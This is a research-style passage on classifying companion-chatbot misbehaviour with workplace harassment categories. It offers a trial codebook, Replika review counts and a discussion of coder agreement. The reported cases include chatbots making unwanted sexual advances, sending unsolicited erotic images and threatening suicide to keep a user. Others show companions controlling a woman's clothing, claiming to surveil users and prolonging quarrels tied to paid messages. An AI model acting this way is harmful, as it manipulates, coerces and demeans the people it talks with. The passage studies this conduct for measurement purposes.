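Her account does not show that anyone made the chatbot quarrel to sell messages. The message limit applied to every conversation, so a long, friendly one could also have used up her allowance. A model that has learned from romantic fiction may start quarrels because fictional couples quarrel. We would want evidence that Bimobimo knew arguments sold messages and encouraged them before calling the episode deceptive selling. Either way, she was paying to end a quarrel, and the payment had nothing to do with sex.

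Chen and Hiniker propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" to benefit the product at the user's expense. They trace the idea to older software, including buttons that shame customers for declining an offer, such as "No, I like paying full price", an example given by De Freitas and colleagues. The term covers the quarrels, the suicide threat, and a blurred picture from a character who claims to have missed the user.

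The newer term groups these cases by method and by who benefits, whereas sexual coercion depends on what the harasser demands. A companion that offered free messages in exchange for an intimate photo could fit both terms, so coders can apply them together. Replacing sexual coercion with the newer term would leave out the fact that the user had to provide something sexual.

Coders would also find it hard to judge whether a message served the product. In the experiment on blame, people rated their intention to stop using the app at 74 out of 100 after reading about the grabbed arm, compared with 46 after a neutral reply. The woman whose companion threatened suicide has become afraid of AI relationships in general, which is unlikely to have benefited the company.

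## Gender harassment: telling an insult from an advance

Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledged that, without context, it can be hard to tell whether sexual talk is "a come on or a put down", and so whether it is unwanted sexual attention or gender harassment. App reviews rarely include that context. One Replika user wanted the app to "stop swearing and abusing sexually", but the swearing could have been insults, dirty talk or both.

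### Sorting by motive or by form

The National Academies distinguish sexual advances from gender harassment by motive. Advances aim at sexual exploitation, while gender harassment aims to insult, humiliate or exclude. The motive behind a chatbot's message depends on who is considered its author. The character may be portrayed as wanting sex, the model has no motive, and the company wants to sell a subscription.

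In practice, researchers sort human harassment by the form of the behaviour rather than its motive, and a coder can do the same with a chatbot's message. The National Academies say that come-ons are not necessarily about attraction, and that more often than not the harasser wants to devalue women or punish people who break gender norms. If motive decided the category, most advances at work would count as gender harassment. Researchers still class repeated requests for a date as unwanted sexual attention, whatever the man hopes to achieve by them.

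Telling an insult from an advance requires deciding separately whether a message seeks sexual or romantic participation from the user and whether it expresses an insulting or degrading attitude about a gender. Some messages do both. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* quotes a popular Character.AI description in which the singer Jungkook is a chief executive and the user is his assistant. When the assistant complains about the workload, he smirks and says, "Good girls don't talk back, do they?" The line is both flirtatious and belittling. A user who picked this scene and enjoys it has not experienced harassment under the appraisal definition, but if the same line offended someone, it would be both gender harassment and unwanted sexual attention.

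### An unsolicited sexual picture

A sexual picture from the chatbot is the hardest case to classify, because the questionnaire and the definition behind it lead to different answers. In the SEQ-W, a display of offensive materials counts as gender harassment. Fitzgerald and colleagues also give the "display or distribution" of pornographic material as an example, which would cover a picture sent in a chat.

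Fitzgerald's category of gender harassment covers only behaviour that is not aimed at sexual cooperation. When a Replika character offers lingerie pictures because it "missed" the user, the offer is an invitation within the fiction, so it looks like an advance. The company's motive, selling subscriptions, fits neither category because it requires neither sex with the user nor contempt for a gender.

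The National Academies list posting pornographic images in an office as demeaning behaviour but treat exposing one's genitals as an unwanted sexual overture. Both acts show a body to someone who did not ask to see it, but a poster usually shows a stranger's body to everyone who passes, while a man who exposes himself shows his own to a particular person. A companion's erotic selfie is closer to exposure because it depicts the character and goes to one user, so it belongs under unwanted sexual attention.

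Moving the picture out of gender harassment makes the results only a little harder to compare with workplace surveys, because the question about displays never fitted its category very well. At the utility company, it had the lowest correlation with the gender harassment scale, .51, while the other four questions ranged from .60 to .73. Gettman later removed a similar question because it loaded on more than one factor.

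A chatbot's request for a sexual picture is easier to classify than a picture it sends. To comply, the user has to undress, take the photo and send it, which is plainly sexual cooperation. The table applies the same reasoning to several kinds of picture, assuming the user did not want the exchange.

| What the chatbot does | Label |
|---|---|
| Sends an erotic selfie with an affectionate message | Unwanted sexual attention |
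| Sends pornography showing someone else, without any invitation (hypothetical) | Gender harassment |
| Sends a sexual picture and jeers that the user could never attract such a woman (hypothetical) | Gender harassment |
| Asks for a nude photo | Unwanted sexual attention |
| Asks for an ordinary photo | Neither, unless the conversation makes the request sexual |

If a subscription offer follows, the coder records it separately and leaves the label for the picture unchanged.

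Nobody can apply this table to the published Replika totals, because Namvarpour and colleagues put photos the chatbot sent and photos it requested under one code and did not report how many reviews concerned each kind.

### What the 2025 definition lets in

Namvarpour and colleagues say that an AI system commits gender harassment when its content reinforces harmful stereotypes, objectifies individuals or engages in sexually inappropriate discourse. They omit two conditions of the original definition, which required the behaviour to convey a degrading attitude about women and not to aim at sexual cooperation.

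Dropping the second condition has the larger effect. An unwanted sexual advance in a chat is almost always "sexually inappropriate discourse", so nearly every case of unwanted sexual attention would also count as gender harassment. The researchers selected their 800 complaints because each described unwelcome sexual behaviour, and almost all of them could fit this wording. A count of gender harassment would then be a poor measure of how often Replika insulted anyone.

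"Objectifies individuals" has a better precedent in the National Academies' definition, which covers behaviour that conveys "hostility, objectification, exclusion, or second-class status" about members of one gender. The 2025 version doesn't tie objectification to gender, so it could include a companion that treats any user as a sexual object. Replika's message that it would tie a user up and have its way with them is objectifying in that broad sense, but it is primarily an advance.

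Because the new definition refers to stereotypes, it covers content that insults nobody in the conversation. For example, a female character who loves cooking and always agrees with her boyfriend may reinforce a stereotype without being hostile to the user. The new definition also does not mention exclusion or intimidation, which the older definitions cover, so a companion that refused to discuss engineering with women would be easier to classify under the National Academies' definition.

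For coding, it makes sense to keep the original definition, add the National Academies' references to objectification, exclusion and second-class status, and leave out "sexually inappropriate discourse". Crude sexual talk can still count as gender harassment when it degrades a gender.

### Evidence of sexist remarks

The clearest reported example comes from the woman whose Character.AI companion threatened suicide. She told Chen and Hiniker that he had earlier said things like "You look like an idiot" and "You're overreacting". When she mentioned putting on a dress for a party, he told her to change because she was "gonna attract some viewers".

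These remarks need different labels. "You look like an idiot" is abusive but not about gender. "You're overreacting" may draw on the stereotype that women are too emotional, although people say it to men as well. The order to change her clothes is the strongest candidate for gender harassment, because it treats a woman's body as something her partner should hide from other men. One way to check is to imagine the same remark made to a man. A jealous partner might tell him to change too, but the worry about "viewers" would make less sense.

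Chen and Hiniker classify the episode as possessiveness, aggression and coercion, and do not discuss it as sexism. Both descriptions can be right, so a coder could record the order as both controlling behaviour and probable gender harassment.

The Replika reviews help little in finding more examples, because the researchers looked for complaints about sexual behaviour and none of their seven context codes covered hostility. Their instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo also mentioned texts that were "otherwise harassing", so the model may have flagged a few reviews about non-sexual abuse, but the annotators then checked its selections. The lack of a code for sexist remarks is therefore weak evidence that Replika did not make them.

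*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) searched for a wider range of harm in about 35,000 conversation excerpts that Replika users had shared on Reddit. Two researchers coded 2,000 of them, and GPT-4o coded the rest. The study identified 10,314 harmful instances, including these:

| Type of behaviour | Instances | Share of harmful instances |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual misconduct | 1,678 | 16.3% |
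| Verbal abuse | 658 | 6.4% |
| Control | 639 | 6.2% |
| Biased opinion | 314 | 3.0% |

The study's "verbal abuse" category includes insults that have nothing to do with gender, such as "You're a failure". Its "biased opinion" category groups prejudice about gender with prejudice about race, religion and politics. Together they account for 972 instances, but the study does not report how many were sexist. Its published examples of bias include hostility towards gay and transgender people but no demeaning remarks about women.

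At work, gender harassment is much more common than unwanted sexual attention. In the Replika excerpts, verbal abuse and biased opinion of every kind were less common than sexual misconduct. This suggests the workplace pattern may not hold for Replika, but the comparison is rough because workplace surveys count people, whereas this study counted instances in excerpts that users chose to post. The study's category of sexual misconduct may also include crude remarks that Fitzgerald would have called gender harassment.

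GPT-4o's labels add some uncertainty. The human coders found harm in 454 of their 2,000 excerpts, or 23 percent, while the final total equals about 29 percent of all the excerpts. Some excerpts may have contained more than one harm, or the model may have applied the labels more readily than the coders did. Its agreement with them, a kappa of 0.66, was acceptable but left room for error in both directions.

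It also matters who started the hostility. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) used OpenAI's moderation tool to find the first message in each conversation that scored above 0.5 for a type of harm. In every category, users sent that message more often than chatbots did. The chatbots then matched the users' rates of harassment and hate speech, and "played along" in 45 to 70 percent of cases. A sexist joke made in reply to the user's own is unlikely to be unwelcome. But the remark about the dress came after the woman had only mentioned her plans for the evening, so these averages do not explain it.

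Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that companion products can produce biased content, but they did not measure how often the products insult women. *AI Companions Decoded*, which summarises tests by the children's media charity Common Sense Media and Stanford experts, reports that products including Character.AI, Nomi and Replika easily produced stereotypes and sexual misconduct. In the charity's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), testers found biased responses from xAI's chatbot Grok even in its mode for children. Grok's companion characters were also possessive and spoke with too much authority about users' lives. This behaviour may resemble the order to change a dress, but it need not involve gender.

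Newer benchmarks have the same gap. Liao and colleagues test verbal abuse and hate speech separately from sexual misconduct, but neither category isolates sexism. *AICompanionBench* (2026) requires annotators to choose one label from a list that includes verbal aggression and control but not hostility about gender. The remark about the dress could be labeled as verbal aggression or control, but in either case the final count would not show that the target was a woman.

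Existing evidence shows that companion chatbots sometimes demean users in gendered terms. One Character.AI user on Reddit, for instance, complained of degrading remarks about people's gender or ability. There is too little evidence to estimate how often this happens.

### Male and unidentified targets

Unwanted sexual attention does not depend on the target's gender, so a coder can apply the label to an anonymous review. Gender harassment is harder to code because a remark has to express an attitude about a gender. Sometimes the wording makes this plain, but in other cases the coder needs to know who received it.

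The 1995 definition mentions only degrading attitudes about women. The National Academies extend it to people of any gender, and they report that men seen as "not man enough" experience more harassment than other men. One of their examples is a man harassed because pornography embarrasses him. If a companion chatbot sent such a man a sexual picture and mocked him for looking away, the picture could be an advance, while the mockery could be gender harassment.

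*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* lists Replika's remark "You can't even get a girlfriend" as verbal abuse, but it may also be a real case of gender harassment. It ridicules the user for failing to attract women, which is a common way of questioning someone's masculinity. The study does not give the user's gender. Gender harassment is a reasonable label if the user was a man, but if the user was a woman who dates women, the insult has a weaker connection to gender stereotypes.

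In another excerpt, Replika responded to a downvote during role-play by calling the user a bitch. The coder does not need to know the user's gender, because the National Academies count crude gendered insults against women or men as gender harassment. Some people use the word as a general insult, so a cautious coder might mark the case as probable.

The character's gender doesn't reliably indicate the user's. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, 87 percent of the popular Character.AI descriptions that gave a gender included at least one man, but this does not mean that most users were women. Few descriptions gave a sexuality, and 36 percent of those that did included a gay character. A coder who assumes that a male character is talking to a woman will sometimes get the target's gender wrong. It is better to enter "unknown" and add a note if the user's own words suggest a gender.

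### Stereotyped characters and women who are not users

A chatbot can also demean women through the character it plays. For *The Partner Who Cannot Refuse*, staff at Diverting Hate, a nonprofit that works against online radicalisation, posed as men in four scenarios and sent 102 prompts to Character.AI, Kindroid and CrushOn.AI. In one scenario, they told the companion that it had no personality, opinions or limits of its own. Character.AI and CrushOn.AI accepted every command, while Kindroid replied, "I'm not yours to own."

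In another scenario, the user claimed that women treat dating as a marketplace and are incapable of loyalty. CrushOn.AI partly agreed, but Character.AI and Kindroid challenged the claim. All three became more sympathetic when he presented his views as hurt feelings. The results support the conclusion that some apps will provide a submissive female character or agree with contempt for women when a user asks for it, which is narrower than Diverting Hate's conclusion that companion apps deliver misogynistic norms to young men.

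A more systematic test would compare male and female characters built on the same model. *AI Will Always Love You* (2025) gave models male or female personas and presented them with abusive or controlling situations. It measured how often each persona chose emotions stereotypically associated with its gender, then subtracted the rate for the model without a persona to isolate the effect of the assigned gender. A strong effect would show that the character was stereotyped, but not that it had insulted anyone.

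Companies can also build stereotypes into their products. Replika's female characters could send erotic selfies about three months before its male characters could. Grok lets users unlock clothing for a companion by talking to it regularly, which treats the character partly as a doll to dress.

Users write many of the characters themselves, and the stereotypes go beyond the submissive girlfriend. One Character.AI character, described as the "annoying pick me girl in your friend group" (a woman who seeks men's approval by setting herself apart from other women), had 29 million interactions and no romantic premise. Male characters can be stereotyped too. A woman in Chen and Hiniker's study disliked her companion's jealousy over her real boyfriend, which she described as a "very masculine, protective response".

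Suppose a man enjoys a private conversation with a submissive female character. The portrayal may demean women, but no woman has received it, so nobody can appraise it as offensive or threatening. The closest workplace concept is ambient harassment, which affects people beyond the direct target. The National Academies compare it to second-hand smoke, and one example is pornography in a shared room. A private chat has no bystanders either, so coders should record a demeaning portrayal separately and not count it as gender harassment of a user.

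The chat might still harm women indirectly by changing what the man expects from them. Diverting Hate makes this argument, but it tested how apps replied and did not track how any men later treated women.

Advertisements are different because women who don't use the apps can see them. Diverting Hate reproduces a Facebook advertisement in which Fling AI invites people to generate images of women modelled on their exes or colleagues. A woman who sees it in her feed is in much the same position as one who walks past a pornographic poster at work. If she finds it degrading, the company is plausibly responsible for gender harassment.

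Some chatbots have also targeted particular women outside the conversation. In another of Diverting Hate's four scenarios, the user asked each companion to play Jess, a woman who had rejected him. All three eventually did, and CrushOn.AI, speaking as Jess, claimed that she had secretly wanted him. A real Jess would not know about this unless the user told her. If he sent her the conversation, she could reasonably call it harassment, but by him rather than the chatbot.

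## A trial coding of the reported cases

The codebook below is original to this reference, and nobody has tested it. It turns judgements about individual cases into rules that another reader could follow. Non-exhaustive searches of research databases and the web found no version of the SEQ for chatbot users, and no study that sorts chatbot messages, or complaints about them, into Fitzgerald's three categories.

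### The nearest precedents

*Unwanted Advances in Higher Education* (Karami, White and colleagues, 2020) used the three categories to sort written accounts of harassment by people rather than chatbots. The 2,379 accounts came from an anonymous online survey of people in academia. An algorithm grouped words that tended to occur together into 45 topics. Three researchers read the ten most typical accounts for each topic, dropped four topics, and assigned the other 41 to categories from the harassment literature. An outside coder then sorted 11 of those 41 topics and agreed well with the researchers (a Cohen's kappa of .80).

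The result is encouraging, but the coder was sorting topics, which is easier than sorting single accounts. Some of the placements are also debatable. The researchers described one topic as being expected to socialise or have sex in order to be included in scholarly work, which sounds like a bribe, but they put it under unwanted sexual attention. They put a topic about sexual remarks and touching under gender harassment, and a nearly identical one under unwanted sexual attention. They put only two topics under sexual coercion and three in a new category, retaliation, which includes punishment for refusing the harasser. The SEQ-W counts such punishment as coercion, so the new category made coercion look rarer. *Hidden in Plain Sight For Too Long* (2019), a similar study of workplace stories, has no separate theme for sexual coercion.

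*ConvAbuse* (2021) coded conversations in which users abused chatbots. Its annotators agreed closely on which examples were sexual harassment (.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that allows for more than two coders). They also labelled 47 percent of the sexist examples as sexual harassment, and about 22 percent of the sexual harassment as sexist. A scheme that allowed only one label would have lost this overlap. Some annotators thought that all sexual harassment was sexist by nature, so a codebook has to specify whether an advance counts as an insult. The rules below count it as one only when the message also degrades a gender.

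### From the target's answer to a coder's judgement

A coder who reads a chatbot conversation has to decide what kind of behaviour it contains and whether the user wanted it. The SEQ doesn't require a coder to make these decisions, because each question already belongs to a category and the woman filling it in knows whether she wanted what happened.

The SEQ also asks every respondent about every behaviour, so people who haven't experienced a behaviour can answer "never". Reviewers choose what to mention, and one who complains about an advance but not about sexist remarks may have received both.

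The coder's own views can affect the result. Huang, Lai and Xin (2025), in *Experimental study of factors influencing observers’ perceptions and reactions to sexual harassment*, had Chinese university students read 85 scenarios based on incidents that women had described online. The researchers had already sorted the scenarios into Fitzgerald's categories. Among the 69 students analysed, gender affected how strongly they perceived a scenario as harassment, and those with more sexist attitudes perceived less of it. Every scenario stated the setting, what the harasser did, what happened next and how the woman felt. App reviews rarely contain all four, which leaves more room for a coder's assumptions. Asking coders about specific features of the text is therefore safer than asking whether something "was harassment".

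Researchers could check coders' guesses about what users wanted by asking the users. *Measuring Machine Companionship* (2025), a questionnaire about companionship, asked participants for their companion's name, which it inserted into later questions, and for two of their conversations. A harassment survey could do the same, asking "Has Sam asked for a photo again after you refused?" where the SEQ-W asks about a supervisor or co-worker. Coders could label the conversations without seeing the users' answers, and researchers could then compare the labels with those answers.

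Such a survey could build on a scale in *Technology-Facilitated Sexual Harassment Against Women and Psychological Dysfunction*, which covers unwanted sexual material, unwanted comments or questions, and unwanted requests. The scale also distinguishes between content about the sender, the recipient and someone else, which would help separate a character's erotic selfie from pornography of a stranger.

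### Message, episode or conversation

The unit of coding could be a single message. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) coded individual turns in Replika and Character.AI chats, with coders reading each turn in the context of earlier ones. This works well for locating a behaviour but is awkward for counting harassment, because one advance that continues over a dozen messages would count as 12 cases.

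A whole conversation is too large a unit to code, because one label could cover either a short exchange or months of chat. Users in the same dataset contributed a mean of 439 turns and a median of 47.

The codebook's unit is the episode, which starts with the first message that might fit a category and ends when ten messages have passed without another or when the session ends. Ten is arbitrary, and a pilot study should try other numbers. Coders mark the messages that support each label so that other researchers can recount by message. They treat a review as one unit because reviewers usually compress an unknown number of episodes into a sentence or two.

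A stop command, a relationship setting or a stated purpose such as "I only want a friend" still applies in later episodes until the user changes it. A plain "no" applies until the end of the episode in which the user says it.

Nguyen and colleagues excluded 41 transcripts that consisted only of role-play, because a character's words may not express the user's feelings. That was sensible in a study of emotional reliance, but a study of harassment would lose too many of the reported cases. Coders should therefore keep role-play and use "cannot tell" when they can't separate the user from the character.

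### The decision rules

Coders enter "yes", "no" or "cannot tell" for each of the three categories. They follow the rules in order and can enter "yes" for more than one category.

1. Establish what the chatbot did. If the text gives only a reaction, such as "creepy", enter "cannot tell" for all three categories and stop.
2. If the text indicates that the user is under 18 and the content is sexual, add the code for minors, whatever the user's reaction. Then continue.
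3. Decide whether the user wanted the behaviour. A complaint in a review is enough to show that they did not. In a chat log, look for a refusal, a setting, a stated purpose or repeated downvotes. If the user invited or plainly enjoyed the behaviour, enter "no" for all three categories and stop. If there is no signal either way, continue, but enter "cannot tell" wherever the rules below would give a "yes".
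4. If the character made a sexual or romantic approach to the user, enter "yes" for unwanted sexual attention. Note whether the advance was the first or a repeat, whether it followed a refusal or breached a setting, and whether it included simulated touch.
5. If the character made something the user values depend on sexual cooperation, enter "yes" for both sexual coercion and unwanted sexual attention. A demand for money alone does not count, and neither does a threat meant to obtain something other than sex.
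6. If the message expressed an insulting or degrading attitude about a gender, enter "yes" for gender harassment, even if it was also an advance.
7. If the user objected to something that fits none of the categories, enter "other" and describe it.
8. Record the severity and any sales offer separately.

Rule 4 does not cover a factual answer to a user's question about sex. Liao and colleagues make a similar exception for educational or clinical discussion of sexual health.

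Some coding schemes allow only one final label and give priority to the most serious. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), a study of online help for people whose abusers use technology against them, labelled a response "damaging guidance" if any part of it was dangerous. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) gives a companion's reply the label for boundaries and referrals if it suggests a crisis line, regardless of what else it contains. Priority rules ensure that a serious feature is recorded even when a milder one is present, but they don't record the combination, so the study of abuse could not report how often sound and dangerous advice appeared together. If each feature has its own label, a researcher can still count responses by their most serious label afterwards.

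"Cannot tell" needs a limit, because almost any short review could leave out a bribe, and a coder who takes the option literally would enter it for sexual coercion nearly every time. Under the rule, coders enter "cannot tell" when the words support two readings, and "no" when the text describes an incident but mentions nothing relevant to the category, so "no" means "not reported". Coders need to practise this. In *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2026), one of the two raters used a "not applicable" label considerably more often than the other, which affected both their raw agreement and their kappa.

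Coders should also record uncertainty separately from severity. The safety scale in *AICompanionBench* runs from extremely safe to extremely unsafe, and its midpoint, 4, is labelled "difficult to tell". A score of 4 could mean that the message was mildly harmful or that the annotator did not understand it.

### Ten cases

The table applies the rules to ten reported cases.

| Reported case | Unwanted sexual attention | Sexual coercion | Gender harassment | Additional codes |
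|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika "hits on" a user who chose the brother setting | Yes | No | No | Breached setting |
| Replika sends blurred underwear photos "for money" | Yes | No | No | Sales offer |
| Replika "assaults" a user who paid for a romantic partner | Yes | No | No | Simulated touch |
| Replika sexualises a user in role-play who has mentioned being a minor | Yes | No | No | Minor |
| A Maoxiang companion indulges his fantasies before answering a question | Yes | Cannot tell | No | Repeated after objections |
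| A Character.AI companion threatens suicide if the user leaves | No | No | No | Other: threat |
| The same companion tells her to change her dress | No | No | Yes | Other: control |
| Replika should stop "swearing and abusing sexually" | Cannot tell | No | Cannot tell | None |
| Replika claims to have recorded a video of the user | No | No | No | Other: claimed surveillance |
| A Bimobimo companion's quarrels use up free messages | No | No | No | Other: quarrels and payment |

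Unwanted sexual attention is the easiest category to apply, with five clear cases. The scheme has no category for the suicide threat, the claimed recording or the quarrels, all of which upset the user or left the user worse off but involved no sexual demand. Difficult cases are overrepresented in the list, so these proportions do not estimate how common each category is. A second coder would be most likely to disagree about the dress, where the link to gender depends on interpretation.

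### What the Replika totals allow

Applying the rules to the 800 Replika complaints would require reading each one, because Namvarpour and colleagues published only code totals and selected quotations. The next table shows where each of their seven context codes most likely fits.

| Replika code | Reviews | Most likely label | What the total does not reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent misbehaviour | 177 | Unwanted sexual attention, repeated | Whether the user had refused |
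| Unwanted photo exchange | 106 | Unwanted sexual attention | Whether Replika sent or requested the photo, and whether it was sexual |
| Seductive marketing scheme | 93 | Unwanted sexual attention, with a sales offer | Whether Replika demanded anything except money |
| Breakdown of safety measures | 85 | Unwanted sexual attention, after a signal | Which signal the user had given |
| Early misbehaviour | 79 | Unwanted sexual attention | Whether the user had given any signal |
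| Inappropriate role-play interaction | 23 | Unwanted sexual attention, often with simulated touch | Whether the user was a minor |
| Unspecified harassment incident | 317 | Cannot tell | Almost everything |

None of the seven codes points to gender harassment, and six point to unwanted sexual attention. This is partly because the researchers were looking for sexual behaviour when they selected the reviews.

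The six specific codes add up to 563:

177 + 106 + 93 + 85 + 79 + 23 = 563

The definition of the unspecified code implies that a review with that code has no other context code. If so, the 563 specific codes belong to the other 483 reviews, so there are 80 more codes than reviews. At least 16 reviews must have more than one specific code, because a review with all six accounts for only five of the extra 80.

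The researchers did not publish which codes overlapped, so any combined figure is a range. For example, between 119 and 199 reviewers complained about photos, seductive marketing or both. The count is 199 if no review has both codes, and 119 if all 80 extra codes come from reviews with both.

The count of sexual coercion depends even more on the definition:

- Under Fitzgerald's definition, which requires a job-related bribe or threat, the count is 0.
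- If every complaint about a paywall counts, it is at most 93, or 11.6 percent of the 800. This assumes that the annotators used the marketing code for every such complaint.
- If repeated advances and unwanted role-play also count as pressure, which the 2025 wording could allow, it is between 213 and 293, or about 27 to 37 percent.

The upper figure in the last range is the sum of the three codes (177 + 93 + 23), and the lower figure subtracts the 80 possible overlaps. Depending on the definition, the same reviews could support a claim that sexual coercion never happens on Replika or that it appears in a third of complaints. Rule 5 falls between these definitions, but the totals can't be used to count cases under it because no code records whether Replika demanded something sexual in exchange for a benefit.

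The 317 unspecified reviews cannot be sorted using only the totals either. Some might be easy to sort with the full text, because the annotators used this code when the context was missing. A review that said only "it hit on me", for example, would lack context but still describe an advance. Others, like the complaint about "swearing and abusing sexually", would remain uncertain even with the full text.

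### Why a rare category looks unreliable

Even a clear rule for sexual coercion may produce a low kappa, because coders will rarely apply that category. In a hypothetical example, two coders read the same 100 excerpts. Each marks five as sexual coercion, and they agree on three of them.

| | Second coder: coercion | Second coder: not coercion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: coercion | 3 | 2 | 5 |
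| First coder: not coercion | 2 | 93 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

They agree on 96 excerpts, so raw agreement is 96 percent. But two coders who each marked five excerpts at random would be expected to agree on 90.5 percent:

0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905

Kappa is therefore much lower than the raw figure:

κ = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.58

This just misses the 0.6 that Namvarpour and colleagues required. A single excerpt can decide whether the category passes, since kappa would have been 0.79 if the coders had agreed on four of their five excerpts and 0.37 if they had agreed on two.

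The same number of disagreements would barely lower kappa if the category were common. If each coder marked 50 excerpts, and 48 of those were the same, raw agreement would still be 96 percent, but kappa would be 0.92. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* identifies this sensitivity to a category's frequency as the major concern about kappa.

The Replika study probably had this problem with its rarer codes. Each round of its reliability test used 10 percent of the reviews, or 80. Role-play, the rarest of the seven context codes, applied to 2.9 percent of the full set, so a typical round would contain two or three role-play reviews. If one coder found two and the other found only one of them, kappa would be about 0.66 instead of 1. The score for that code is therefore weak evidence of how well its definition works.

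It would be wrong, however, to dismiss 0.58 as a statistical quirk. At least one coder marked seven excerpts as coercion, and they agreed on only three of those. The 96 percent comes mostly from 93 excerpts that neither coder marked. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) recommends checking how common each label is and calculating agreement separately for positive and negative decisions. In the example, positive agreement is twice the number of shared marks divided by all the marks the two coders made:

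(2 × 3) / (5 + 5) = 0.60

Negative agreement is about 0.98. Together, the two figures show that the coders can recognise ordinary excerpts but often disagree about coercion.

Switching to Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, raises the score for the same table to 0.96. This does not solve the problem, because coders who each marked 5 percent of excerpts at random would score about 0.90 on AC1, compared with 0 on kappa. In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, three coders looked for bias in chatbot responses, where it was uncommon, and scored 0.30 on Krippendorff's alpha but 0.96 on AC1.

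A better remedy is to include more possible cases in the reliability test. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) checked a language model's coding against a human's on a sample that included extra examples of uncommon behaviours. For sexual coercion, researchers could select excerpts in which a chatbot mentions a condition, a reward or a threat, and mix them with randomly chosen ones, because a search for obvious words would miss subtle bribes. Agreement on this sample would show whether coders can apply the rule, but the share of coercion in it would not show how often coercion occurs.

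Some categories may be too rare even for this. Nguyen and colleagues could not calculate agreement for 13 of their 35 types of harm because the final data contained no confirmed cases of them. "Boundary violation" appeared once in 114 conversations. At that rate, finding 50 examples would take about 5,700 conversations.

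## Coding schemes made for companion chatbots

Researchers who study harm by companion chatbots have mostly written their own categories instead of adapting Fitzgerald's. Their schemes also cover lies, violence and self-harm, and tend to put all sexual harassment under a single label. Three 2026 benchmarks (standard sets of test cases for comparing AI models) build on the taxonomy in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, for which Renwen Zhang and colleagues searched Replika users' Reddit posts for many kinds of harm.

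### Thirteen behaviours in six categories

Zhang and colleagues studied 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 Replika users posted between 2017 and 2023. They based their first codebook on general lists of AI harms, such as financial loss and loss of agency. Two researchers tried it on 400 excerpts and found no suitable category for manipulation, sexual harassment or infidelity. The team then rewrote the codebook around what the chatbot did, drawing on research on personal relationships, and arrived at 13 behaviours in six categories.

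| Category | Behaviours | Instances | Share of harmful instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | Sexual misconduct; antisocial behaviour; physical aggression | 3,539 | 34.3% |
| Relational transgression | Disregard; control; manipulation; infidelity | 2,676 | 25.9% |
| Misinformation and disinformation | False or misleading claims | 1,931 | 18.7% |
| Verbal abuse and hate | Verbal abuse; biased opinion | 972 | 9.4% |
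| Substance abuse and self-harm | Substance abuse; self-harm and suicide | 772 | 7.4% |
| Privacy violations | Spying, or claiming to spy, on the user | 424 | 4.1% |

Sexual misconduct makes up 1,678 of these instances, or 16.3 percent, and only false or misleading claims are more common. The first category's 34.3 percent is not a rate of sexual harassment, despite what the category's name may suggest, because more than half of its instances are antisocial behaviour or physical aggression, such as a proposal to rob a bank "just for fun".

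The researchers counted an unwanted advance as sexual misconduct only if the user explicitly showed discomfort, refused or asked the chatbot to stop. In their example, Replika narrates grabbing a user by the hair and kissing them, and the user writes "STOP". This rule makes the label easy to check, but it misses users who hated the advance and closed the app without objecting. For harm in general, the researchers also counted behaviour that nobody had complained about if it could have had bad consequences.

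### Perpetrator, instigator, facilitator and enabler

Zhang and colleagues also describe four roles a chatbot can play, depending on who started the harmful behaviour and whether the chatbot took part directly. Most of their examples for the last three roles concern drugs, self-harm or violence, so the sexual examples below are hypothetical.

| Role | Who starts | What the chatbot does | Sexual example |
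|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator | The chatbot | Carries out the behaviour | Makes an unwanted advance |
| Instigator | The chatbot | Encourages the user to do something harmful | Suggests secretly filming a partner |
| Facilitator | The user | Joins in or helps | Helps write a threat to publish a woman's photos |
| Enabler | The user | Approves, or fails to object | Agrees that a girlfriend's refusal does not matter |

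Fitzgerald's categories cover cases where the chatbot is the perpetrator and the user is the target. In the other three examples, the victim is someone outside the conversation. One man asked a companion to play Jess, the woman who had rejected him, which made the chatbot a facilitator. A scheme limited to harassment of users has no label for that role.

It can be difficult to decide who started the harassment in role-play. One user wrote that their character fell to the ground, and Replika narrated shooting the character in the head and then having sex with the corpse. The user started the scene, but Replika introduced the violence, so the researchers treat Replika as the perpetrator. The same reasoning applies when a user begins an erotic scene and the chatbot turns it into an assault.

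The study gives examples of the roles but doesn't count them, so it does not show how often Replika started the harm. The researchers write that an AI in the perpetrator role is "directly responsible". That goes too far if it means that no one else is responsible, since only people at Luka can retrain or restrict the software.

### How two benchmarks changed the sexual category

CompanionHarm, a benchmark from Zhang's group, keeps the 13 behaviours. Liao and colleagues report that it contains 1,391 real companion conversations, 420 of them unsafe.

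*AICompanionBench* uses Replika screenshots posted on Reddit between January 2021 and January 2026. It keeps eight of the behaviours and drops five, including infidelity and disregard. It also renames sexual misconduct "sexual behavior" and extends the definition to conversations in which the user enjoys the sexual talk, so these get the same label as conversations in which the user tells the chatbot to stop.

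About 48 percent of the benchmark's 2,123 conversations have this label. Set beside the earlier 16.3 percent, the figure could suggest that harassment had tripled, but the two are shares of different things. If Zhang and colleagues had used only the eight behaviours that the benchmark kept, sexual misconduct would have been 28 percent of their harmful instances:

1,678 / 5,973 ≈ 0.28

The comparable figure for *AICompanionBench*, excluding its 465 harmless conversations, is about 61 percent. The remaining gap could come from the wider definition, the later period or the fact that the researchers read only conversations that at least four of six language models had flagged as unsafe.

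The researchers then tested 20 language models on the finished set. For sexual behaviour, 19 had a precision of at least 80 percent, meaning that at least 80 percent of the conversations they gave this label were labelled correctly. None reached that level for manipulation. Sexual content is easy to recognise, and this definition does not require a model to judge whether the user wanted it, which is harder.

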